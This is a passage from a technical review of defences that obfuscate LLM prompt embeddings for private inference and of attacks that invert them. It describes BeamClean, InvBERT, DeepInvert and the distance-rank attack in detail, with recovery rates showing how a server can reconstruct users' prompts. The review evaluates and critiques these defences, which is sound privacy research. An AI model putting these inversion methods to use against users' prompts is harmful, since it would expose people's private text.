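Kale and colleagues did not test how well the target model still performed on the noised vectors. Roberts and colleagues did, using constant Gaussian noise on the same Llama model and averaging the results over eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The average fell by 20 percentage points at every ε below 42. Above that, the model's performance began to improve, but the nearest-neighbour attack then recovered almost every token.

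If both papers calculated ε the same way, BeamClean's Gaussian result at ε = 15 falls in the range where the noise had already badly degraded the model's performance. A user who needed good answers from this model would have to use weaker noise, and an attacker could then read the prompt without BeamClean.

BeamClean matters more when the defender can tolerate heavier noise. DP-Forward and Split-and-Denoise both aim to keep the model useful at noise levels where nearest-neighbour attacks fail, which gives an attacker good reason to use sentence context. Kale and colleagues did not run BeamClean on either complete system.

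### The learned defence, and who ran the tests

Kale and colleagues tested BeamClean only on input-independent noise. They say that the attack also applies to noise that depends on the input, but that its effectiveness there needs further experiments. Their abstract nevertheless presents the work as evidence that learned, input-dependent defences are necessary and robust. The experiments support at most the claim of necessity, by showing a weakness in input-independent noise. They don't test a learned defence, so they provide no evidence that one is robust.

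The four researchers work at Protopia AI, which develops such a defence, the Stained Glass Transform. It uses a trained network to choose the noise for each prompt. They published the paper on it in June 2025, a month after BeamClean, and included a test of the attack on four versions of the defence.

BeamClean barely outperformed nearest neighbour in that test. Against the version of the defence trained with the full set of objectives, nearest neighbour failed on 86.77 per cent of tokens and BeamClean on 86.66 per cent. The largest difference between the two attacks for any version was 1.2 percentage points. Roberts and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence resists more sophisticated attacks.

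The rates agree to within a tenth of a point, which also suggests that the prior had almost no influence and that BeamClean was in effect repeating the nearest-neighbour attack. A prior with real weight in the score should change many guesses, correcting some common words and introducing errors in some rare ones. A wrong noise model could explain the lack of influence. BeamClean assumes causal noise, but the transform shifts each vector by an amount that depends on the whole prompt, including later tokens. The earlier experiments also used only noise centred on zero. Roberts and colleagues do not report which noise model they fitted, or whether they adapted the attack to their defence.

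The company's commercial interest is a reason for caution about the comparison between the two kinds of defence. Its researchers attacked both constant noise and their own defence with a method designed for constant noise, and their defence breaks that method's assumptions. The commercial interest is no reason to doubt the gap in the Gaussian run, since Bayes' rule predicts that an attacker who uses context will do better.

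## DeepInvert: training an attack on the noised embeddings themselves

BeamClean needs a formula for the noise, and it gained almost nothing against the Stained Glass Transform, whose noise doesn't fit a simple formula. An attacker who can run the obfuscation software can instead obfuscate a large amount of their own text, keep the original tokens as labels, and train a neural network to turn the vectors back into tokens. DeepInvert, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, does this and also trains on intercepted vectors whose text the attacker doesn't know.

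### An attacker who can make labelled examples

The attacker in these experiments is the server. It sees every vector the client sends, knows the model's architecture, and can imitate the obfuscation on shadow data. It lacks only the random numbers the client drew. This attacker is stronger than the one in BeamClean, but it is realistic for defences that add noise. The client software contains the noise settings, and in several of these schemes the provider trains the client's part of the model.

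The client runs the first three layers of the model and adds noise to their output, not to the token embeddings. The output still has one vector per token, usually called a hidden state, but each vector also depends on the surrounding tokens. These layers hide little on their own. With no noise added to BERT hidden states from film reviews, a nearest-neighbour search in the embedding table still recovered 94.5 per cent of the tokens, and a trained attack recovered all of them.

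### InvBERT: decoding as classification

DeepInvert builds on an attack that Kugler, Münker and colleagues developed for a different purpose in *InvBERT* (2021). Copyright often prevents literary scholars from sharing the novels they study. One idea was to publish BERT's hidden states instead of the text, and Kugler and colleagues wanted to know whether a reader could rebuild the books from them.

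They ran BERT on millions of passages of fan fiction and older novels to collect pairs of a hidden state and its token, then trained a classifier with 24 million parameters to predict the token from the hidden state. It rebuilt about 97 per cent of unseen sentences without error. When trained on 1 per cent of the text, it still rebuilt about 65 per cent.

Those hidden states had no noise. To attack noised hidden states, the attacker adds the same kind of noise to the training examples. Training then pushes the network's output towards the probability of each token given the noised vectors. BeamClean calculates that probability from a noise formula and a language-model prior, whereas the network learns both from examples. For their version of InvBERT, Huang and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a full language model of the same type as the target, so that the attack can also use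 context.

With enough training data of the right kind, such a network would approach the best token recovery rate any attack can reach. A more elaborate attack can therefore help only if the shadow data differ from the real vectors or if ordinary training doesn't reach the optimum.

### Adding the intercepted vectors

DeepInvert trains on two kinds of data. On labelled shadow data, the network f minimises the usual classification loss,

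−(1/L) Σ_i ln f(x)_{i, y_i},

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt and f(x)_{i, y_i} is the probability that the network gives to the correct token y_i at position i.

The correct tokens for intercepted vectors are unknown, so DeepInvert trains the network to make consistent predictions instead. It makes two copies of each intercepted prompt and replaces random vectors with a placeholder, 20 per cent of them in one copy and 40 per cent in the other. The network's prediction from the lightly masked copy becomes the target for its prediction from the heavily masked one. To match that target, the network has to infer hidden tokens from their neighbours, so it learns context from the text the attacker wants to read.

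The idea comes from FixMatch, a 2020 method for recognising images, which turns each confident prediction into a single label. With tens of thousands of possible tokens, that label is too often wrong. But after a few rounds of training, the correct token is usually among the network's top 100. DeepInvert therefore uses soft labels. It keeps the target probabilities of the 500 likeliest tokens and minimises

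(1/L) Σ_i Σ_v q_{i,v} · ln(q_{i,v} / t_{i,v}),

where t is the target probability, q is the probability from the heavily masked copy, and v runs over those 500 tokens.

A network that learns from its own latest predictions can reinforce its mistakes. The targets therefore come from a teacher, a second copy of the network whose weights θ change slowly. After each training step,

θ_teacher ← 0.998 · θ_teacher + 0.002 · θ_student,

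which makes the teacher roughly an average of the student over the last 500 steps.

DeepInvert alternates between the two losses because adding them together worked poorly. Early predictions are mostly wrong, and the losses can pull the weights in conflicting directions. Each round of training starts with labelled steps and ends with unlabelled ones, whose share grows from 30 to 70 per cent by the last round. Training takes two to five hours on one NVIDIA H800 GPU against BERT-sized models, and one to two days on four H800s against the larger models.

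### Renormalisation and denoising

DeepInvert also renormalises each noised vector before passing it to the network, shifting and rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It does this because the defences produce vectors on very different scales, and a pretrained network works best when its inputs are on a scale similar to that of its training data.

Denoising uses principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The attacker finds these directions from clean shadow vectors, keeps the top K out of H, and projects each noised vector onto them. If the columns of P are the retained directions, a noise vector g becomes PPᵀg. For isotropic noise, which has the same variance σ² in every direction, the expected energy (squared length) after projection is

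E‖PPᵀg‖² = σ² · tr(PPᵀ) = Kσ².

The noise energy before projection is Hσ², so a fraction K/H remains afterwards. Keeping 384 of 768 dimensions halves the noise energy. The hidden states lose much less, because most of their variation lies along the retained directions.

Halving the noise energy sounds more useful than it is. If the clean vectors lie entirely within the retained directions, then for any token w with clean vector x_w,

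‖y − x_w‖² = ‖PPᵀy − x_w‖² + ‖y − PPᵀy‖².

The last term is the same for every token, so removing it doesn't change which token is nearest. The discarded noise lies in directions where the tokens don't differ, so it didn't help conceal them. The projection doesn't help an ideal decoder for Gaussian noise, but it may help a trained network, which no longer has to learn to ignore those directions.

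### The same ε under four kinds of scaling

Four of the nine defences that Huang and colleagues tested add noise to hidden states: DPNR, CAPE, DP-Forward and TextObfuscator. They differ mainly in how they scale the vectors before adding the noise. The scaling determines the sensitivity, and an error in the sensitivity makes the stated ε wrong too.

*Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020) introduced DPNR, which shifts and scales each vector so that its smallest coordinate is 0 and its largest is 1, then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every coordinate. That scale assumes a sensitivity of 1, which bounds the change in one coordinate but not in the whole vector.

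Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, give a simple counterexample. The vectors (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in every coordinate, so the differences sum to the number of dimensions, and the stated ε must be multiplied by that number. For one 4,096-dimensional Llama vector, an ε of 15 becomes 61,440. They trace the error to a 2015 paper that Lyu and colleagues followed without adopting its adjustment for the number of coordinates. They also describe another text-privacy system that calibrated Laplace noise to straight-line distance. The same mistake probably explains BeamClean's Laplace labels.

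DPNR has a second protection, which is to delete a random share μ of the words first. Lyu and colleagues prove that this lowers ε to

ε′ = ln((1 − μ)·e^ε + μ).

The formula helps most when ε is small. At ε = 15, deleting a tenth of the words lowers it by only about 0.1.

*CAPE* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2021) originally repeated DPNR's error, but a later version corrects it. The corrected scheme divides each vector by the sum of its entries' absolute values. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the scheme adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε. CAPE also trains the client's layers to make the writer's gender, location and age harder to predict.

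DP-Forward scales the whole prompt's matrix to a fixed length and adds Gaussian noise, so its ε covers all tokens at once. *TextObfuscator* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) doesn't scale its vectors. It trains the client's layers to gather words with similar roles, such as people's names, around a shared point, then adds Laplace noise so that neighbouring words blur together. Without a limit on the vectors' size, the sensitivity isn't finite, and ε is only a label for the noise level. A model trained with this noise could also weaken its effect by making the hidden states larger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme lacks a mathematical proof.

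A calculation with idealised vectors shows how much the scaling matters. Suppose two unrelated hidden states each have 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates. The table gives the distance between them after scaling, in standard deviations of the noise at ε = 15. For DP-Forward, the prompt has 32 tokens and δ is 10⁻⁵.

| Defence | Scaling before the noise | Distance at ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|
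| DPNR | Smallest coordinate to 0, largest to 1 | about 65 |
| CAPE, corrected | Absolute values add up to 1 | about 0.34 |
| DP-Forward | Whole prompt to a fixed length | about 0.35 |
| TextObfuscator | None | depends on the model |

With the same ε, the noise is nearly 200 times stronger under CAPE than under DPNR. At DPNR's distance of 65, the noise hides nothing. At CAPE's distance of 0.34, an attacker choosing between two equally likely vectors would be right only about 60 per cent of the time, even with the correct distance measure for Laplace noise.

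### Medical questions at ε = 15

Huang and colleagues tested DPNR and DP-Forward on text generation with Meta's Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts were medical licensing exam questions, many of which describe a patient. The team measured utility with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence and model | ROUGE-1, no defence | ROUGE-1, with defence | InvBERT recovery | DeepInvert recovery |
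|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNR, Llama3-8B | 0.804 | 0.725 | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| DPNR, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.960 | 0.043 | 27.3% | 33.1% |
| DP-Forward, Llama3-8B | 0.804 | 0.023 | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| DP-Forward, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.960 | 0.000 | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Only DPNR on Llama kept the model useful, and in that setting the attacker recovered almost all of the text. InvBERT alone recovered 95.2 per cent, so DeepInvert's additions made almost no difference. Even an attack without a trained decoder, which searches for input vectors that would produce the observed hidden states, recovered 83.2 per cent. On company emails from the Enron collection, DeepInvert recovered 94.4 per cent, and the model again kept about nine-tenths of its score.

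DPNR's guarantee is thousands of times weaker than stated, so this result is little evidence of how much a real ε of 15 can protect. It does show that a user who follows DPNR's published recipe with this model and setting has almost no privacy.

The same recipe on Qwen nearly destroys the model's output. Huang and colleagues measured the average size of the numbers in the hidden states, which was 0.366 for Llama and 0.084 for Qwen, compared with 0.056 for the noise. They attribute the difference in recovery to the ratio of hidden-state size to noise size, which is about 6.5 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen.

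DPNR's scaling probably explains why the models differ so much. The two most extreme coordinates set the scale for all the others, so one very large coordinate squeezes the rest close together. In the idealised example, if one coordinate in each vector were 60 times the typical size, the distance between the vectors would fall from 65 standard deviations to between 6 and 7. DPNR's protection therefore depends on a few outlying values that the user is unlikely to check.

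The 8 per cent recovery rate against DP-Forward probably doesn't come from information in the vectors. With noise calibrated to the whole prompt at ε = 15, the vectors carry at most about 1.4 bits about the text on average. If the implementation used half the required noise, as DP-Forward's original experiments seem to have done, the limit would be about 5.5 bits, which is still far too little to identify 8 per cent of the tokens in a long question.

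The rates also suggest guessing, because they are nearly the same for both attacks and both models. On emails, all four lie between 3.6 and 3.8 per cent. An attacker who knows that the prompt is a medical exam question can fill in many common words and stock phrases without looking at the vectors.

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 to mark sensitive tokens, such as names, diagnoses and measurements. DeepInvert recovered 95.4 per cent of them from DPNR on Llama, about the same as its overall rate. Under DP-Forward, however, it recovered a larger share of the sensitive tokens (15.1 per cent on Llama) than of the rest. This is probably because GPT-5.6 was instructed to mark whole phrases, such as a blood pressure reading with its label and units. Much of such a phrase is easy to guess, so this measure overstates how well an attack recovers the actual values.

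### Which parts of the attack matter against noise

DeepInvert outperforms InvBERT more clearly on RoBERTa, a model similar in design to BERT. On film reviews protected with DPNR at ε = 10, DeepInvert recovered 77.3 per cent of the tokens and InvBERT 63.5 per cent.

| Preparation of the noised vectors | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Denoising only | 27.8% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
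| Renormalisation only | 31.6% | 74.1% | 86.6% |
| Both | 34.9% | 78.5% | 86.9% |

Renormalisation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It adds no information, because it only removes each vector's mean and scale. Without it, recovery was 60.5 per cent at both ε = 10 and ε = 15, even though the noise at ε = 15 is a third weaker. The attack's training, not the noise, must have limited recovery. A defender who had tested only the attack without renormalisation would have seriously overestimated the protection.

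Denoising adds at most about four points, far less than one might expect from halving the noise energy. Reducing the vectors further, to 256 dimensions, made the results slightly worse.

The consistency training also contributes little here. A second ablation on DPNR at ε = 10 started from plain FixMatch, which recovered 75.3 per cent. Masking and soft labels together raised this to 77.3 per cent. But the full attack scored 77.3 per cent in one ablation and 78.5 per cent in the other at the same nominal setting, so the two-point gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. Without the preparation steps, DeepInvert did slightly worse than InvBERT. Huang and colleagues don't report results for InvBERT with renormalisation, which would be the natural next comparison.

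The intercepted vectors probably help more when the attacker's shadow data come from a different domain than the target text. Huang and colleagues trained both attacks on 60,000 Wikipedia sentences and then attacked film reviews. Against DPNR at ε = 10, InvBERT fell from 63.5 to 44.9 per cent, while DeepInvert fell only from 77.3 to 71.6 per cent. A network trained only on encyclopaedia articles tends to predict the wrong words in a film review, and training on the intercepted vectors can correct this. This out-of-domain test is more realistic for a chatbot provider, who may not know what a particular customer writes about.

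Heavy noise removes the advantage. When InvBERT recovers very little, the teacher's predictions are too poor to learn from, and DeepInvert becomes unstable.

### Labelling sentences and labelling words

Some noise defences do better on simple classification. Huang and colleagues report that CAPE, and DP-Forward at low ε, can keep accuracy on the film reviews while limiting token recovery. Each review needs only one yes-or-no answer. The client's three layers can compute part of that answer and repeat it across many positions, so the server can still recover it even when the noise hides the individual words.

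Zhou and colleagues had found similar results with heavier noise in 2023, also using RoBERTa and an attack of the InvBERT type.

| Defence and task | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with defence | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPNR, film reviews, ε = 0.5 | 94.4% | 87.8% | 4.4% |
| DPNR, news topics, ε = 1 | 94.7% | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| TextObfuscator, film reviews, ε = 1 | 94.4% | 91.5% | 5.5% |
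| TextObfuscator, news topics, ε = 1 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 3.4% |

The loss of accuracy in sorting news by topic is very small. These results rest on tests rather than a guarantee, because even at ε = 0.5, DPNR's corrected ε for one RoBERTa vector is 384. Zhou and colleagues' attacks also came before renormalisation, so they may have been weaker than necessary.

TextObfuscator's protection depends heavily on the noise level. At ε = 3, Huang and colleagues recovered 91.6 per cent of the film-review tokens from RoBERTa with DeepInvert and 79.3 per cent with InvBERT. The scheme's designers recommend ε = 1, which means three times as much noise, and this reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. These results show that the scheme leaves little room to reduce the noise, but they don't refute the low recovery rates at the recommended setting.

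DP-Forward's original results showed higher accuracy than its stated noise allows, and the same check applies here. On a balanced yes-or-no task, the maximum accuracy is about 55 per cent at ε = 1 and 92 per cent at ε = 15, so high accuracy at a low ε would suggest that too little noise was added.

Labelling individual words is harder. On CoNLL-2003, where the model has to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, CAPE and DP-Forward both had an F1 score of zero at the recommended values of ε. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

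Zhou and colleagues reported an F1 of 84.5 per cent for CAPE on the same task at ε = 5, with a recovery rate of 10.4 per cent. They describe CAPE as using DPNR's scaling, so they probably tested the uncorrected version, which adds far less noise. This may explain why the two papers report opposite results for CAPE at a similar ε.

CAPE's noise doesn't by itself make the task impossible if the scheme scales each token's vector separately. CoNLL-2003 has nine labels, so a client could put a vector's whole weight on one of nine coordinates, and at ε = 15 the server would recover the right label about 99 per cent of the time. But the client would then have to do the labelling itself, in only three layers, and the server would have nothing useful to do.

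### The 73.5 per cent result

DeepInvert's main result is a recovery rate of 73.5 per cent against ObfusLM, compared with 26.2 per cent for InvBERT. ObfusLM (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works differently from the noise defences. The client shuffles the vocabulary into a secret order and groups similar tokens into clusters. It then replaces each token's vector with a randomly weighted mixture of vectors from its cluster and gives the server the altered table. From then on, the client sends only shuffled token numbers.

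The scheme aims for (k, ε)-anonymity, which means each token must be hard to distinguish from at least k tokens in its cluster, but need not be hard to distinguish from the rest of the vocabulary. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, had recommended this standard after breaking SentinelLMs, an earlier scheme that shuffled the vocabulary and applied a secret geometric transformation to the vectors. The transformation left the differences between neighbouring coordinates unchanged, so they could recover every token by comparing those differences.

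ObfusLM draws its random weights once, so the same word always enters the model as the same altered vector. It therefore resembles a substitution cipher, in which every intercepted prompt gives more clues to the same secret. Shadow data help less because the attacker has to generate them with a different secret. Huang and colleagues trained on seven imitations of the defence, each with its own random choices, so that the network would learn features that don't depend on those choices. DPNR adds fresh noise and has no lasting secret, which explains why intercepted vectors help so much more against ObfusLM.

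The 73.5 per cent rate also depends on which prompts the attacker trains on. In the main test, the unlabelled training data included the 872 film reviews that the attack was then tested on.

| Unlabelled prompts used in training | Recovery on the 872 test reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 50 other reviews | 40.2% |
| 1,821 other reviews | 54.5% |
| 1,821 other reviews and the 872 test reviews | 73.5% |

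The training set in the last row is larger and also includes the test reviews. But going from 50 to 1,821 other reviews added only 14 points, so another 872 of those would probably have added just a few. Most of the 19-point jump must come from training on the vectors that the attack later decodes.

A real server could do the same, because it can store a customer's vectors and spend the seven to ten hours that training against ObfusLM takes. The 73.5 per cent rate applies to those stored prompts. For a new prompt that the server decodes on arrival with a network it has already trained, 54.5 per cent is the better estimate.

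## The Stained Glass Transform and other learned perturbations

Most of the defences described so far add noise of the same strength to every text. A learned perturbation comes from a neural network that reads the prompt and computes a separate change for each embedding vector. Training can steer these changes into directions that barely affect the remote model's answers, so they can be much larger than random noise for the same loss of utility. The Stained Glass Transform, which Roberts and colleagues developed at Protopia AI, works this way.

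### The constant-noise baseline

In Roberts and colleagues' tests of constant Gaussian noise, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost about 20 points at every ε below 42, and nearest-neighbour search recovered nearly every token above that. There may be no ε that both protects the text and keeps the answers useful. BeamClean reports a nearest-neighbour recovery rate of 42.1 per cent for the same model at ε = 15. If both papers calculated ε in the same way, that rate would rise to 99 per cent in the simplified table at an ε of about 24. Between 24 and 42, the noise would then hide almost nothing, and the model would still lose about 20 points.

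This can happen because the attacker can recover the token by searching the embedding table, while the frozen model does no such search. At ε = 42, the noise vector would still be almost four times as long as the token's own vector, but, as before, little of it points towards any other token, so the search still works. The model was also never trained on inputs like these.

### A shift and a spread for every position

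The Stained Glass Transform is a transformer, smaller than the target model, that runs on the user's side. It reads the clean vectors of the whole prompt, x = (x₁, …, x_n), and produces two vectors for each position, a mean shift μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate. The client then sends

y_i = x_i + μ_i(x) + σ_i(x) ⊙ n_i,

where n_i is a fresh draw of standard normal noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Because μ and σ depend on the whole prompt, the same word gets a different shift and a different amount of noise in different sentences. The target model's weights stay frozen, so the server can run its usual software.

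The training loss combines competing aims. Its utility term grows when the target model predicts differently on the transformed vectors than on the clean ones, so this term alone would favour leaving every vector unchanged. A mutual-information term favours outputs that reveal little about the input, and a cosine term uses the angle between each vector and its transformed version to push the two apart.

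Mutual information measures how much seeing y reduces an observer's uncertainty about x, on average over all prompts. It is the difference between two entropies:

I(X; Y) = h(Y) − h(Y | X).

For a fixed prompt, the output is Gaussian, so the second entropy is the sum of ln σ over all coordinates plus a constant. The first entropy is hard to calculate because the outputs for all possible prompts form a mixture of Gaussians, with one component per prompt, and no exact formula exists for the entropy of such a mixture.

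Two shortcuts don't work well. The first rewards large σ and ignores h(Y). The network could then double both σ and the distances between the outputs of different prompts, leaving the prompts as easy to tell apart as before. The second replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same covariance, which gives an upper bound on h(Y) that can be far too high. With two equally likely prompts, the mutual information can't exceed one bit, but the bound keeps growing as the two outputs move apart.

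If mutual information really is low, no attack can do well on average, whatever language model it uses. But mutual information is an average over prompts, so it can be low even if a few prompts leak completely, whereas differential privacy limits the worst case.

The formula also shows that the mean shift alone hides nothing. If σ were zero, each prompt would produce a distinct grid of vectors, and someone with a copy of the transform could in principle work out which prompt produced it. Only the noise makes the outputs of different prompts overlap. The shift can help by moving those outputs closer together, so that less noise is needed to make them overlap.

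### Small losses, and many personal details recovered

On Llama-3.3-70B, the transform lowered average utility by only 0.38 points, and a nearest-neighbour attack failed to recover 98.22 per cent of tokens. On the smaller model, constant noise did not come close to matching both results at once.

The results were weaker on PUPA, the collection of user prompts behind the PAPILLON benchmark. As described earlier, nearest neighbour and BeamClean both failed on about 87 per cent of tokens in this test against the version trained with the full loss. But the attacker recovered about 47 per cent of the personal details by Roberts and colleagues' score.

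That is far more than we would expect from the token rate. An attacker who recovers 13 per cent of tokens, scattered at random, would get both tokens of a two-token name less than 2 per cent of the time. One possible explanation is that the transform leaves names and numbers more exposed than other words. The target model often can't answer correctly without the exact name but can without an exact "the", so the utility term would tend to keep changes to names small.

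The score may also be too high, because it can count an invented name as a leak. Until someone reports exact matches, a user with names to protect shouldn't rely on the 87 per cent figure.

### The distance-rank attack

A transform can defeat nearest neighbour, which always picks the closest token in the embedding table, without hiding the text. For example, a transform could push every vector directly away from its own token, so that this token was always the farthest of the 128,256. Nearest neighbour would then always fail, but an attacker who picked the farthest token each time would recover the whole text.

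Roberts and colleagues tested an attack based on this idea. For each transformed vector, the attack ranks every token in the table by distance. It then finds the rank at which the true token appears most often, and picks the token at that rank for every position. Against a version of the transform trained with the cosine loss, the usual nearest-neighbour test failed on 99.98 per cent of tokens, but the rank attack failed on only 3.21 per cent.

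To find the right rank, the attacker needs some transformed vectors whose text is known. Anyone who can run the client software can make them. An attacker without the software could instead try the ranks one at a time, starting with the nearest and the farthest, until the output is readable text.

The cosine loss fails here because it controls where a vector goes but not how uncertain its origin is. A consistent displacement makes nearest-neighbour search fail often but leaves the mutual information between the original and transformed embeddings high.

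The rank attack is a useful check, but it learns only one number from its examples. If the true token's rank varied with the word and its neighbours, the attack would miss most tokens, while a neural network might learn the pattern.

### A bound on one coordinate at a time

Roberts and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on reconstruction. It uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, a framework that converts a limit on mutual information into a limit on an attacker's chance of success. The limit applies to a single feature, which is one number in an embedding vector, not to a token.

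A token can be easy to recover even when every feature is hard to recover, because the attacker can combine a little information from each of thousands of features. Identifying one token among 128,256 takes about 17 bits. A Llama-3.2-1B vector has 2,048 numbers, so if each provided independent information, less than a hundredth of a bit from each would be enough.

With constant Gaussian noise at the level where nearest neighbour recovers 99 per cent of tokens in the simplified table, an attacker who sees only one noised coordinate can correctly guess the sign of its clean value about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A guarantee that no attacker could do better than 55 per cent on any single coordinate would therefore be true even though the text was almost completely exposed.

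A limit that covered tokens would require the mutual information between the text and all the coordinates together, which is much harder to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

### An attacker trained on the transform's outputs

Roberts and colleagues ran only the nearest-neighbour, rank and BeamClean attacks. They did not train a network on the transform's own outputs. Huang and colleagues attacked other defences that way, using shadow data.

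In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the Stained Glass Transform on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the transform from the published description, with a 1.6-billion-parameter network on the client's side. A nearest-neighbour attack recovered 11.12 per cent of tokens from their version, while a trained attack of the InvBERT type recovered 98.58 per cent.

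The rebuilt transform was much worse for utility than the original, as the scores show.

| Test | No defence | Rebuilt transform |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 97.25 | 92.43 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 81.95 | 30.30 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 77.45 | 26.06 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.09 | 34.66 |

A score of 30 per cent on MMLU is close to guessing, because each question offers four answers. PIQA offers two, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and a score of 26 suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. The training clearly did not reach the balance that Roberts and colleagues report, and a better-trained transform might respond differently to the attack. Lin and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

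Even so, this is the most informative test of the design so far. A nearest-neighbour attack recovered similar shares of tokens from the rebuilt transform and the original version tested on PUPA (11 per cent from one and 13 per cent from the other), but a trained attacker recovered almost all the text from the rebuilt version. The target model could no longer use the text, but the vectors still contained it, so the transform's poor utility did not protect the text.

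The same trained attack did less well against DP-Forward, where it recovered 77.08 per cent of tokens, compared with 37.82 per cent for nearest neighbour. A second network can learn to reverse a learned shift because the shift is a fixed function of the prompt. Training helps less against fresh random noise, which has no such fixed relation to the prompt. It is still unclear how much of the original transform's protection comes from the noise and how much from the shift. Protopia AI could find out by training an inversion network on its own released versions.

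In Lin and colleagues' own method, AloePri, the client shuffles the vocabulary in a secret order and gives the server a copy of the model with matching changes to all its weights. The MMLU score stayed at 80.61, and the best of five attacks recovered 13.51 per cent of tokens. Because the shuffle is fixed, it preserves token frequencies, but an attacker who knew the customer's typical word frequencies had the right token among 100 candidates only 16.51 per cent of the time. The provider has to host a separate altered model for each secret order, which is unnecessary when only the input is perturbed.

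### OSNIP: a learned perturbation with a key

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, combined a secret with an unmodified server model. Their network R takes a token's vector x and a user's secret key k, and outputs a perturbed vector y = R(x, k). A trusted third party trains the network using gradients from the server's model and then gives it to users. The loss is

KL(f(x) ‖ f(y)) + λ₁ · max(0, |cos(x, y)| − m) + λ₂ · max(0, s − ‖R(x, k₁) − R(x, k₂)‖).

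In the first term, f is the server model's predicted distribution over next tokens, and the KL divergence measures how much the perturbation changes it. The second term pushes y towards a right angle with x and stops once their cosine is below a margin m. The third pushes the outputs for two different keys at least a distance s apart, because otherwise the network could ignore the key. Training relaxes the last two terms whenever the first gets too large. The client also rescales each perturbed vector to its original length.

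Cao and colleagues support the design with a theorem about high dimensions, where almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. With 5,120 dimensions, at most about 1.5 directions in 100 billion deviate from perpendicular by more than a margin of 0.1. If a larger share of directions preserves the model's output, some of those directions must also be nearly perpendicular to the original vector.

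The theorem doesn't establish how large that share is. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, random noise of the same length as OSNIP's perturbation destroyed the meaning, so directions that preserve the output may be very rare. The trained network is better evidence than the theorem that such directions exist. The theorem also doesn't limit what an attacker who knows the mapping can recover, so a perpendicular vector isn't necessarily private.

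The perturbation did not reduce Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over ten benchmarks, which was 74.8 per cent with it and 74.7 per cent without. On that model, the true token was never among the ten nearest to its perturbed vector. On the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it was the nearest token 5.17 per cent of the time. The perturbation adds about a millisecond per prompt.

A second attack, vocabulary matching, did much better. The server holds the whole model, so it can read the hidden states that the perturbed vectors produce. At each position in turn, it runs every token in the vocabulary through its own copy of the model and keeps the one whose hidden state is closest to the observed one. This recovered 48.05 per cent of tokens from the first layer of Qwen3-32B and 49.51 per cent from the fifth layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Cao and colleagues point out that most of the recovered tokens were common function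 words. Without those, the rate was between 5 and 18 per cent, depending on the model and layer.

Their measurements also show why the model still works. The perturbed vectors start out nearly perpendicular to the clean ones, but after several layers the hidden states become similar to those of the clean prompt, which preserves the answers. These layers run on the server, which could train a decoder on hidden states from ordinary clean text and apply it to the deeper hidden states without the key or the perturbation network. Cao and colleagues don't report testing this.

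The value of the key is clearer from an experiment on Qwen3-32B, in which the attacker had full access to the perturbation network.

| Version | Recovery without the right key | Recovery with the right key |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 100% | not applicable |
| Key, without the third loss term | 100% | 100% |
| Full OSNIP | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows show that an unkeyed transform gives no protection against someone who has a copy of it, and that a network can learn to ignore its key. The last row resembles encryption, where anyone with the right key can read the message. Its zero comes from an attacker who used a wrong key as if it were the right one. A stronger attacker could train on outputs for many random keys and look for features that all of them share, as Huang and colleagues did against ObfusLM's secret shuffling. An attacker could also narrow down the key using text known to be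 in the prompt, such as a standard system message.

### A transform for Qwen3.8-27B, and how it failed

In October 2026, Roopa and Roopa, two researchers at the company Spinal, published a very similar transform without a key and showed how to break it (*Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*). They trained a network of 55.6 million parameters against the frozen Qwen3.8-27B. Like the Stained Glass Transform, the network reads the whole prompt and outputs a shift and a noise level for each position. The training loss combines a utility term, a cosine term, a term that keeps each vector's length roughly constant, and a small reward for larger noise. Roopa and Roopa turned the noise off for all their tests, so only the shift could hide the text.

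On 1,490 MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 80.7 per cent. This average understates the disruption, because 68 correct answers became wrong and 45 wrong ones became correct. On most of the 68, the model had only narrowly favoured the correct answer, and only three were among the 597 questions on which it had been most confident. The 0.38-point loss that Roberts and colleagues report is also an average, so it could conceal a larger number of changed answers.

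Nearest neighbour failed on 30.1 per cent of content tokens, averaged over the questions. The failure rate was 41.5 per cent for prompts of up to 96 tokens, the maximum length in the training data, and 13.0 per cent for prompts of 385 tokens or more.

Making the shift smaller didn't improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. At 80 per cent of full strength, nearest neighbour recovered all but 1.1 per cent of tokens, yet 48 answers still went from right to wrong. At half strength it recovered every token, and the transform still spoiled 33 answers. As with constant noise, the model's answers get worse at strengths well below those that hinder the attacker. Giving the cosine term more weight in training hid up to 39.6 per cent of tokens, but roughly doubled the number of spoiled answers.

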